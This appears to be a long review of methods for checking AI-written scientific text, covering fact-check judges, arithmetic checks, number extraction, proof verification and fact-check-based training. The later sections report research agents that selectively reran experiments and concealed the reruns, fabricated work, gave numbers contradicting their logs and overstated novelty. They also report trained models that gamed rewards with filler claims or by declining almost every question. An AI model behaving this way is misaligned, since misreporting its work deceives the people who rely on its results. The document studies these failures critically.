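Wang and colleagues found weak results on two collections of scientific answers, one about vaccine adjuvants and one about catalysts. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE scored 52.6% and 51.6%, and VeriScore scored 60.3% and 61.9%. ElementCheck reached 74.0% and 62.8% with a larger model, Qwen3-235B.

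An error can also survive because the checker never extracts the claim. VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini gave no verdict on about a third of the sentences in these two collections. With GPT-5.1, it gave no verdict on three quarters of the sentences about catalysts. Some of these gaps may come from Wang and colleagues' method of matching claims to sentences, but a score that covers a quarter of a text is weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest.

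### Errors in the answer key

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels, and many test sets contain wrong or debatable ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets. The label on each example records whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the official label and its reasoning seemed sound to three LLM judges, the researchers examined the case themselves.

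Of the 344 examples examined, 117 had a wrong official label, 159 had an ambiguous answer, and only 68 were clear model mistakes. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole collection, and ambiguous examples made up 9.1%.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, but MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine. It was overtaken by OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models, which had scored slightly lower before. On the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck had agreed with the official labels more often than any other judge, while o1 had rarely agreed with them.

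The selection method may explain part of this change. An example could enter the ambiguous group only if one of the four models disagreed with its label, so other models that reason similarly would tend to score badly on that group. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Wrong labels that all four models accepted also stayed uncorrected. The researchers warn against applying the combined 16% to the original test sets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

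SciFact was cleaner than most of the other sets, with one ambiguous example out of 90. Judges did well on it, with GPT-4o scoring 94.4 out of 100 on macro-F1 and MiniCheck 89.8. With so few examples, one answer changes a score by about one point, so these scores barely distinguish good judges from each other.

GPT-4o's high score is hard to reconcile with Goo and colleagues' finding that it rejected 54% of supported claims from the same collection. The two teams used different prompts, and Seo and colleagues discarded statements that looked too vague to verify, about a quarter of a SciFact sample. A judge's error rate evidently depends on the prompt and the choice of claims as well as the model.

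In almost half of the 68 clear mistakes, the model missed a fine detail of the statement, and in more than a third it misread the evidence. Overgeneralisation accounted for 9% and numerical errors for 7%. The small share of numerical errors does not show that judges handle numbers well, since it also depends on how many of the statements contained numbers.

### The case for cheap checks

The main argument for atomic checks is that people cannot read everything. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in *DeepFact*'s test set, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeated reviews. Working alone, they correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers, even in their own fields. Those claims were deliberately difficult, and four in five were unsupported, but an expert's first reading is also an imperfect standard.

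The automated procedures are far cheaper. For answers averaging 465 words, VeriScore needed about 45 model calls and 34 searches, while SAFE needed 125 calls and 94 searches. Wang and colleagues' tool needed 26 calls and 21 searches. DeepFact's agent costs much more, at $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the total to $42 but makes the checks moderately less accurate.

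There is good evidence that these checks catch plainly false statements when the relevant passage is available. Qwen3 missed only 2 of 152 contradicted claims, and scores on SciFact are high. The evidence is weaker when the checker must search for evidence itself. SAFE flagged about four fifths of the unsupported claims in *DeepFact*'s test, but about half of its flags were on supported claims. A reader with time to check the flags could still find many false statements this way, but a developer who used the same verdicts as an automatic score would also penalise a model for many true claims.

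## Slightly wrong numbers and the limits of recalculation

Recalculation gives the same result every time and often doesn't require the source. It also avoids the need for LLM judges, which misread evidence and disagree with one another. But it catches a wrong number only if it is inconsistent with other numbers.

### Impossible means

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced an arithmetic check for averages of whole-number scores, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Whole-number scores add up to a whole number, so the mean of 20 scores must be a multiple of 0.05. A mean of 3.47 is impossible because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50.

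To test a mean, a program multiplies it by the number of scores N, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by N and checks whether the result matches the reported mean. For a mean reported to D decimal places, about 10ᴰ − N of the 10ᴰ possible decimal endings cannot occur. With 20 scores and two decimal places, 80 of the 100 endings are impossible, so about one in five random values passes. With 75 scores, three in four pass, and with 100 or more, all do.

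A percentage with one decimal place is a proportion given to three decimal places, so the check works on groups of up to 1,000. For example, it is impossible for 29.1% of 847 people to have agreed with a statement, because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

Real errors aren't random, and a small one can be easier to catch than a large one. Suppose a mean must be a multiple of 0.05, and someone mistypes one digit of 3.45. If the last digit is wrong, the check catches eight of the nine possible errors and misses only 3.40. If the first decimal is wrong, the check always misses the error, because the new mean, such as 3.75 or 3.95, is still a multiple of 0.05.

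Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 had means they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine data sets, and confirmed a reporting error in every one.

False alarms happen when the person running the check misunderstands how the researchers computed a mean. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether men can smell sexual arousal. A critic reported impossible means in the studies, but the researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. The mean of 3.47 would also be possible if 20 people each answered three questions, because their 60 answers could total 208, and 208/60 rounds to 3.47.

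### P-values that do not match their tests

The program statcheck recomputes p-values from the reported results of statistical tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Recomputing it is possible because it follows from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size and the number of groups. Böschen (2024) gives the made-up example "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23" in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*. The correct p-value is 0.045, so the example presents a statistically significant result as non-significant.

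Estimates of statcheck's catch rate differ. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), its developers reported a catch rate between 85.3% and 100%, depending on the settings, and a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. According to Böschen, a critic who reanalysed the developers' evaluation put the catch rate at 52%.

Coverage is probably the bigger problem. statcheck reads only results reported in American Psychological Association style. Böschen shows that it skips a result if a semicolon replaces the comma before the p-value, or if an effect size appears between the test statistic and the p-value. It also misses most results in tables. The output doesn't list skipped results, so a text without warnings may contain no errors or no results that statcheck could read.

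A consistent p-value can also be the wrong one to report. Researchers who run many tests on the same data should correct for this, because some tests will look significant by chance. If they forget, the uncorrected p-value still matches its test statistic and passes the check.

### Correct numbers with the wrong label

GRIM and statcheck compare numbers with one another, so neither can detect a set of numbers that someone has copied accurately from the wrong place. Consider an invented trial of a cancer drug in 1,200 patients. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rate on the drug with the rate on placebo, is 0.94 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.10). The trial has therefore not shown that the drug prolongs life. Among patients under 65, the hazard ratio is 0.71. An AI system writes this summary:

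> In a trial of 1,200 patients, the drug reduced the risk of death by 29% (hazard ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.93, p = 0.01).

GRIM does not apply, because a hazard ratio is not an average of whole-number scores. Recalculation finds no error, since a hazard ratio of 0.71 is a 29% reduction and the interval implies a p-value of about 0.01. A program that searches the paper for the hazard ratio, its interval and the p-value will find all three together. But the summary is false, because it applies results from the younger patients to the whole trial.

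Other labels can be wrong in the same way. An AI can report a six-week result as a one-year result, a 12 mmHg fall in blood pressure as a 12% fall, or a comparison with placebo as a comparison with standard treatment.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) found a real case while testing *MetaRigor*, their system for meta-analysis (the pooling of results from several studies). SELECT2 was a trial of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes the clot causing a stroke. In hospital, 42 of 178 patients died after thrombectomy and 44 of 174 died without it. By 90 days, 68 of 177 and 71 of 171 had died. OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent, reported the hospital deaths as the 90-day deaths.

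That understates the death rate by about 15 percentage points in each group. But the relative risk, which meta-analyses often pool, is 0.93 either way, so a reader checking whether the trial's result looked plausible would have seen nothing odd.

### How often AI systems extract the wrong numbers

Xie and colleagues compared how well five systems could find trial results used in ten published meta-analyses. Each system received the studies and a list of the results to find, defined by comparison, population, outcome and time point. The answer key contained 195 results of four or six numbers each, and a result counted as correct only if every number matched. Two researchers prepared the key independently and agreed on 97% of the entries before discussing the rest.

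The researchers ran every system on two language models. The counts in the table follow from the percentages they report.

| System | Complete results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Of which wrong | Complete results with GPT-6.1 Terra | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 199 | 29 (15%) | 144 | 10 (7%) |
| Codex CLI | 195 | 30 (15%) | 126 | 6 (5%) |
| OpenHands CLI | 179 | 39 (22%) | 123 | 8 (7%) |
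| meta-pipe | 103 | 24 (23%) | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Manalyzer | 64 | 1 (2%) | 61 | 3 (5%) |

Some of the wrong results are numbers for outcomes that the trial did not report, according to the key. With GPT-6.1 Terra, most systems had a much lower error rate but also left out more results, which the error rate alone does not show. MetaRigor correctly found 134 of the 195 results with GPT-6.1 Terra and 170 with DeepSeek.

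Unlike the other systems, MetaRigor also attaches every number to a location in a source document, and a program rejects the whole result if any location is invalid. Before this check, MetaRigor had 209 complete results, 35 of them wrong. The check removed six wrong results and four correct ones, a catch rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The other 29 wrong results had a valid source location for every number.

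A stricter program could also confirm that the number appears at that location. It would catch some misread figures but accept the hospital deaths from SELECT2, because they appear in the trial's report.

Xie and colleagues do not break the errors down by type, but *meta-pipe* (2026), the paper behind one of the five systems, lists the main ones: wrong tables, the wrong main outcome, and confusion between all the patients in a trial and those who followed the treatment plan. The system already checks that values fall within a sensible range and agree with one another. In Xie and colleagues' test, it reported that 58 patients in one group had died or needed constant care, when the correct number was 36, and used the wrong figure in later calculations.

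Tan and D'Souza (2026) report a much worse result in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. They gave two models papers from five fields and found that the models almost never extracted a complete record in which the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size were all correct. The models swapped causes and outcomes, attached numbers to the wrong variables, and merged separate results. This test was harder in that the models had to find every association in a paper themselves, whereas Xie and colleagues told their systems which results to look for.

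Neither study measures errors in ordinary summaries. A summary usually repeats a few prominent numbers, which may be easier to get right than an entry deep in a table, so summaries could have lower error rates than these studies found.

### Whether a verifier notices a changed number

An LLM judge can compare labels as well as values, so in principle it could catch errors that a text search misses. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested whether models notice a changed value, which is the easier part of that task. They took true statements from a collection of fact-checked claims, altered the numbers to make the statements false, and gave the models the correct evidence. The table shows the share of altered statements each model rejected.

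| Change to the number | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on altered numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range that excludes the true value | 93% | 82% | 96% |
| Wrong value after "about" | 93% | 85% | 96% |
| Random value of the same length | 90% | 87% | 99.5% |
| Wrong value, switched between digits and words | 86% | 70% | 96% |
| Inverted value | 39% | 27% | 98% |
| Number replaced by # signs | 17% | 9% | 100% |

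GPT-5.4 Pro's average was 74%, but the last row lowers it unfairly. A statement with its number blanked out is incomplete rather than false, and a model could reasonably accept the rest of it. Without that row, the average is about 87%, so GPT-5.4 Pro missed about one changed number in eight. It also wrongly rejected 22% of the unaltered true statements.

The inverted values are a more serious weakness, although there were only 52 of them. *NumPert* (2025), an earlier test of other models, also found that the models had the most trouble with inverted and blanked-out numbers.

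Slightly wrong numbers are harder to catch than very wrong ones. Without the extra training, Qwen3-8B misjudged 12% of statements when the new value was within 10% of the old one, and 3% when it differed by more than 100%. These figures probably understate its difficulty with small changes, because most of the statements were already false before the change, and the model rarely accepts those.

Training on altered numbers nearly eliminated the errors in the table, but it made the model worse at a related task. Aarnes and Setty tested it on 5,227 claims from another collection, each paired with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence. The versions contained different numbers, so one supported the claim and the other contradicted it. The untrained model classified both versions correctly for 84% of the claims, and the trained model for only 54%. For example, the trained model classified "$24.9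 million" as supporting the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which had been enough to catch the errors in its training data.

When Aarnes and Setty trained the model on both collections together, it scored 98% on each. The weakness therefore came from the choice of training examples, not a limit of the model. A developer who had tested only on the first collection would have missed it.

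These tests mostly use non-scientific claims, give the models the right evidence, and ask them to detect changed values, not correct values with the wrong label. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a small test that included mislabeled values. Researchers planted errors in a table of data that people had extracted from documents, then asked a language model to check the table. The model found one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the 40 misplaced entries. Current models may do much better, but these citations would have made the wrong entries look verified.

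### Numbers linked to the code that produced them

When an AI system analyses data itself, a program can trace each number to the calculation behind it. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, data-to-paper, built by Roy Kishony's group at the Technion in Israel. Data-to-paper takes a data set, chooses a question, writes and runs the analysis code, and drafts a paper.

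The program gives every number in the code's output a label. The model must write each number in the results section as a link to its label, and the program rejects the text if a link is missing or does not match. To report a new number, such as an odds ratio derived from a regression coefficient, the model writes a formula and the program does the arithmetic. If a number is unavailable, the model must write "[unknown]", which stops the run. A reader can click through from a number in the text to the formula, the table, the output file and the lines of code.

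Ifargan and colleagues read the generated papers and checked the analyses by hand.

| Task | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about one of two public data sets | 10 | 2 with major errors |
| Repeat a published study of newborn care | 10 | All analyses correct, 2 papers with errors of interpretation |
| Repeat a published comparison of many prediction models | 10 | 90% with errors |
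| The same comparison with fewer models | 10 per version | 10–20% with errors |

In three further runs of the hardest task, a person added two or three one-sentence comments, and all three papers were accurate. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. The group produced the papers in the table before it added the links, so the rates do not show whether the links prevent errors.

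The types of error are more informative. In all ten papers on the public data sets, the tables matched the output of the code. One of the two bad papers misinterpreted a correct analysis and drew conclusions beyond its scope. The other's analysis did not justify its claims about political parties and social media. Links from the numbers in both papers to the code that produced them would all have been valid. The papers in *ScientistCrew*, written by newer models, also combined accurate numbers with overly broad claims.

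A link guarantees a number's value and origin, but not that the sentence around it describes the number correctly. If a model had analysed the invented cancer trial, the 0.71 could link to the code for patients under 65 while the sentence described all 1,200 patients. The link would still help, because a reader who followed it would see that the code selects only the patients under 65. With a plain text match, the reader would have to find the right table and work out what each row means.

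### When the proof is certain

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole argument, not just the numbers in it. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code in a language called Lean, which then verifies it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking, and any proof it accepts is correct. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe how the kernel checks proofs without anyone having to trust their source, which suits proofs written by AI.

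The proof establishes only the formal statement, the version of the theorem written in Lean. A paper usually also states the theorem in ordinary language, and the kernel does not compare the two. They can differ because a symbol has an unfamiliar definition. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that a − b is at least 0 for any two natural numbers a and b. If a paper describes this as "the difference between two natural numbers is never negative", that sentence is false under the usual meaning of subtraction, even though the proof is correct.

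The formal statement can also contain an assumption that the prose leaves out. If no object satisfies the assumption, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. For example, anything is provable about whole numbers that are both even and odd.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the prose, but that is much less work than checking the proof, because they only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Definitions from Lean's shared library have had many users, so the ones written for a new proof deserve the closest reading.

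## Conclusions that go beyond the evidence in AI scientists' reports

The reports written by Kosmos, an AI system for analysing scientific data, let readers compare the accuracy of results with the accuracy of the conclusions drawn from them. Each statement links to the code behind it or to a published paper. Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a research question. It runs analyses and literature searches for up to 12 hours, using the results of each round to choose the next, and then writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

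### How scientists judged 102 statements

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested the reports' accuracy using 102 statements from three reports. They sorted the statements by origin into data analysis, literature, and synthesis, which interprets or combines results. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported, refuted or unsure. If an expert was unsure because of the wording, the team clarified the statement and asked for a definite answer.

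| Type of statement | What the evaluator did | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data independently | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Searched the literature for support | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The paper gives only percentages and the total, but the counts used here are the only ones that fit. Synthesis statements made up 19% of the sample and 38% of the errors (8 of 21). With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be from about 36% to 77%. If they were as accurate as the other statements, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Edison's team also chose the reports and ran the evaluation.

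The accuracy figures for data and literature statements don't measure whether the linked code or papers support those statements. Evaluators did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so a true statement would have counted as accurate even if its citation didn't support it. They were also told that numbers need not match exactly, so a slightly wrong number could pass.

Evaluators had instructions to assume that the results underlying synthesis statements were correct, so all eight failures came from the step between the results and the conclusion. In a real report, the results can be wrong too. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis, and errors in the analysis and the synthesis are independent, both will be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

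Part of the gap may come from different standards for "refuted". It usually meant that the data or the literature disagreed with a statement, but for synthesis it meant that the conclusion did not reasonably follow, so some of those conclusions could still be true.

### Correct results and a weak inference

One of the refuted conclusions came from an experiment on mice. One group cooled down after researchers activated certain neurons. Another group received the same activation but stayed warm, and a control group received none. Kosmos calculated that one type of membrane fat was on average 31.0% polyunsaturated in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm mice and 30.6% in the controls, which did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos concluded that the change in composition was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The evaluator rejected this because the controls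 fell between the other two groups and because such a small change might have no effect on membranes.

A reader could confirm all three averages by following the link to the code, but no database entry or calculation can show whether the averages justify the conclusion.

Kosmos also drew a sound conclusion from the same experiment. Two substances rose together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons. The evaluator agreed, since the neurons had been activated in both groups. A program that checked only links and numbers would pass both conclusions.

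The same problem occurs in a case that Mitchener and colleagues present as a success. Kosmos's estimates for 15 substances in the mouse brains matched the original researchers' almost exactly (R² = 0.998). Kosmos then ruled out the possibility that the brains were making nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from scratch. The data recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brains were producing it, so Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion is not definitive.

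The Kosmos team suspects that the system does badly on synthesis because it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. The team knew of no reliable automatic test for whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Each "discovery" in a report contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five would be wrong.

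Automatic reviewers have since improved. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers: Towards Autonomous Policy Evaluation*, measured how often models detect errors in policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in a set of papers with one error each. That figure combines many types of error, so it does not show how often the model recognises a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The false-alarm results come from an older model.

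### Summaries broader than the study

Chatbots also overstate other people's research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek.

A summary overgeneralized if it made a broader claim than the original. It might leave out which people the finding applied to, change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. For example, "the drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men" might become "the drug lowers blood pressure". Even when prompted to be accurate, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases.

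The models' summaries were also more likely than human-written ones to contain a broad generalization, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70) in Peters and Chin-Yee's direct comparison. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. An odds ratio exaggerates differences in likelihood unless the outcome is rare. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalization, the same odds ratio would put the models at about 55%, or 2.7 times as likely.

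Models were twice as likely to overgeneralize when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. The reason is unclear. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the study tried only a few types of prompt, so another wording might work better. An obvious one to try is a prompt that lists the details to keep, such as the sample and the time period.

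Newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, although Claude models were more faithful to the originals. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Grawitch replies in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A claim can be broader than the study and still be true, because other studies may support it. An automated fact check that searches the wider literature would be right to accept such a claim, but it would still mislead a reader who wants to know how much this study adds. Comparing the summary with the study could reveal the difference, though LLM judges have had trouble recognising over-generalised claims even when given the right passage.

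### What research agents write about their own results

An agent that runs its own experiments can also choose which results to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

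Both agents reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a higher score. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. The agents' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

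A program that compared the reported score with the logs would pass the report, because one of the runs did achieve that score. To find the problem, a checker would have to count the runs in the logs and compare that count with the number of runs in the report.

The agents also made their methods sound newer than they were by describing them in detail while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the reports "weren't directly untrue", so they resemble the reordered summaries that atomic fact checks accept. An LLM judge may not reliably catch this problem. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty.

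Two newer models had probably encountered SDPO in training, so their scores are not comparable, but their reports had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report never mentioned SDPO. Fable 5.1 described one change as its main innovation, though that change had contributed little to its score.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found more honest reporting, but conclusions that still went beyond the evidence. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

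One agent had to design a way to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The results behind that conclusion appear to have been sound. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it every time.

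The agent's own AI reviewer had also noticed the leap, objecting that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general absence. Detecting the problem did not fix it, because the agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The other paper's reviewer complained that its heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done. A check that rewards cautious wording could make the hedging worse.

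This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also objected to the choice of experiments, the lack of new ideas and the unclear writing, so the scores do not measure overstatement alone. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have encouraged one of them to turn a failed search into a general claim.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In a repeat of one of Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, it reported a negative result honestly, but in Epoch's test it inflated its score. Epoch had given it a score to beat, which may explain the difference, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

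Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested many more papers. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to existing studies, on questions proposed by scientists who had mostly worked at US national laboratories. Each submission included the code and logs. An LLM judge found that 114 of the 135 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its logs. A paper failed the check if it failed any one criterion, so the 84% failure rate may include papers without serious fabrications.

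Some newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. As *Beyond fabrication* explains, the judge graded every submission four times, which reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

A claim about work that never happened should be easier to catch than a weak inference, because the logs contain no trace of the work. But EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of 64 self-assessments by the agents were too lenient. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' other conditions, even when the reporting was honest.

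### Overstatement by human authors

Human scientists overstate their results too. In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined reports of 72 medical trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. In 42 of them (58%), the abstract's conclusion contained "spin", wording that made the treatment look more beneficial than the results showed. Researchers whose trials find no significant effect have an unusually strong temptation to exaggerate, so the rate for all research is probably lower.

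*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) notes that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which do not specify how many people or which ones. Language models frequently use the same style in summaries, so some of their overgeneralization may come from imitating scientific prose.

Mitchener and colleagues did not ask evaluators to judge conclusions from human papers in the same way, so Kosmos's 57.9% cannot show whether it overreaches more than a typical scientist. Peters and Chin-Yee did compare models directly with human writers, and found that the models overgeneralized more.

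If authors exaggerate a result in their abstract, a model that summarises the abstract may exaggerate it further. Comparing the summary with the abstract could detect only the exaggeration that the model added.

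## Training models on fact-check scores

A model trained on automated fact-check scores might make fewer false claims, or it might drop difficult claims and add filler. Researchers have tested this mostly with requests for biographies and other general knowledge, so the results apply only indirectly to scientific writing.

### Why filler claims pay

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a method from Meta that scores a model's long answers with VeriScore during training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which reproduces the method under the name FactGRPO, gives the reward as

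r = S/(1 + T) + a · log(1 + S) + b · J

Here T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and S is the number it finds supported. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. In the main version a is 0 and b is 0.1, so most of the reward comes from the first term.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, two of them false. The table shows how four versions of it score on the first term.

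| Version of the answer | S | T | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Ten true but irrelevant claims added | 18 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Both false claims deleted | 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Both false claims corrected | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

The ten filler claims raise the score by 0.13, although both errors remain. Deleting or correcting the errors raises it slightly more, but the model must first identify which claims are false. It can add filler without doing so, and 16 filler claims would raise the score as much as deleting both errors.

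The formula also discourages useful claims that the model is unsure of. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the chance that VeriScore supports it is greater than the current S/(1 + T), which is 73% for the original answer. A relevant claim with a 60% chance of support would therefore lower the expected score, while a truism would almost certainly raise it.

The judge's verdict counts for at most 0.1, so it cannot always prevent this. In the example, the answer with filler would get a higher reward even if the filler made it lose the judge's preference.

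Two answers from the reproduction's first run, which left out the judge, show the problem. A request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez produced a statement that the model had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the first term. A request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, which scored 0.84.

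### Five methods on one small model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares FactGRPO with four other methods, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like FactGRPO, FLAME and FactAlign train on fact-check scores for long answers. KnowRL and FAITH mainly reward correct short answers and give credit for declining to answer some questions.

The table shows results for 490 biographies, scored with VeriScore, and 1,000 difficult short questions from the SimpleQA test. The share of supported claims is an average over answers, and an answer with no claims counts as zero.

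| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Share supported | Short questions declined | Right when answering | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
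| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

No method clearly beat the base model overall. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points on biographies, using a measure that combines the share and number of supported claims and excludes irrelevant ones. But that gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers slightly raised the number of claims expected in a full answer.

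FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because it makes almost no claims. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On a second set of long-answer prompts, it averaged 0.1 claims per answer, and its share of supported claims was 10%. Excluding answers with no claims would have raised that share to 78%.

FLAME declined more short questions than the base model, which raised its accuracy on the ones it answered. It gave 32 right answers and 117 wrong ones, compared with 34 right and 154 wrong for the base model. A reader might well prefer FLAME's behaviour, though the difference in overall accuracy is not statistically significant.

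The released version of KnowRL shows a much larger shift of this kind. Its reward gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model declined 93.0%, up from 10.2% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, although its right answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, mostly because the model answered far fewer questions.

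The same reward didn't always have this effect. When the researchers trained KnowRL themselves with the settings in its paper, the model declined only 0.2% of training questions by the end. In four runs that used other settings or skipped a preparatory stage, the model ended up declining at least 97%. Declining increases the model's reward, but the training settings also determine whether the model learns to do it.

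### Did training add filler?

According to the reproduction study, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain filler claims, and its reward tends to be higher for answers with more of them. The study calls this reward hacking. But the base model's answers contain about as much filler, so the results show an incentive to add filler but don't show that training added any.

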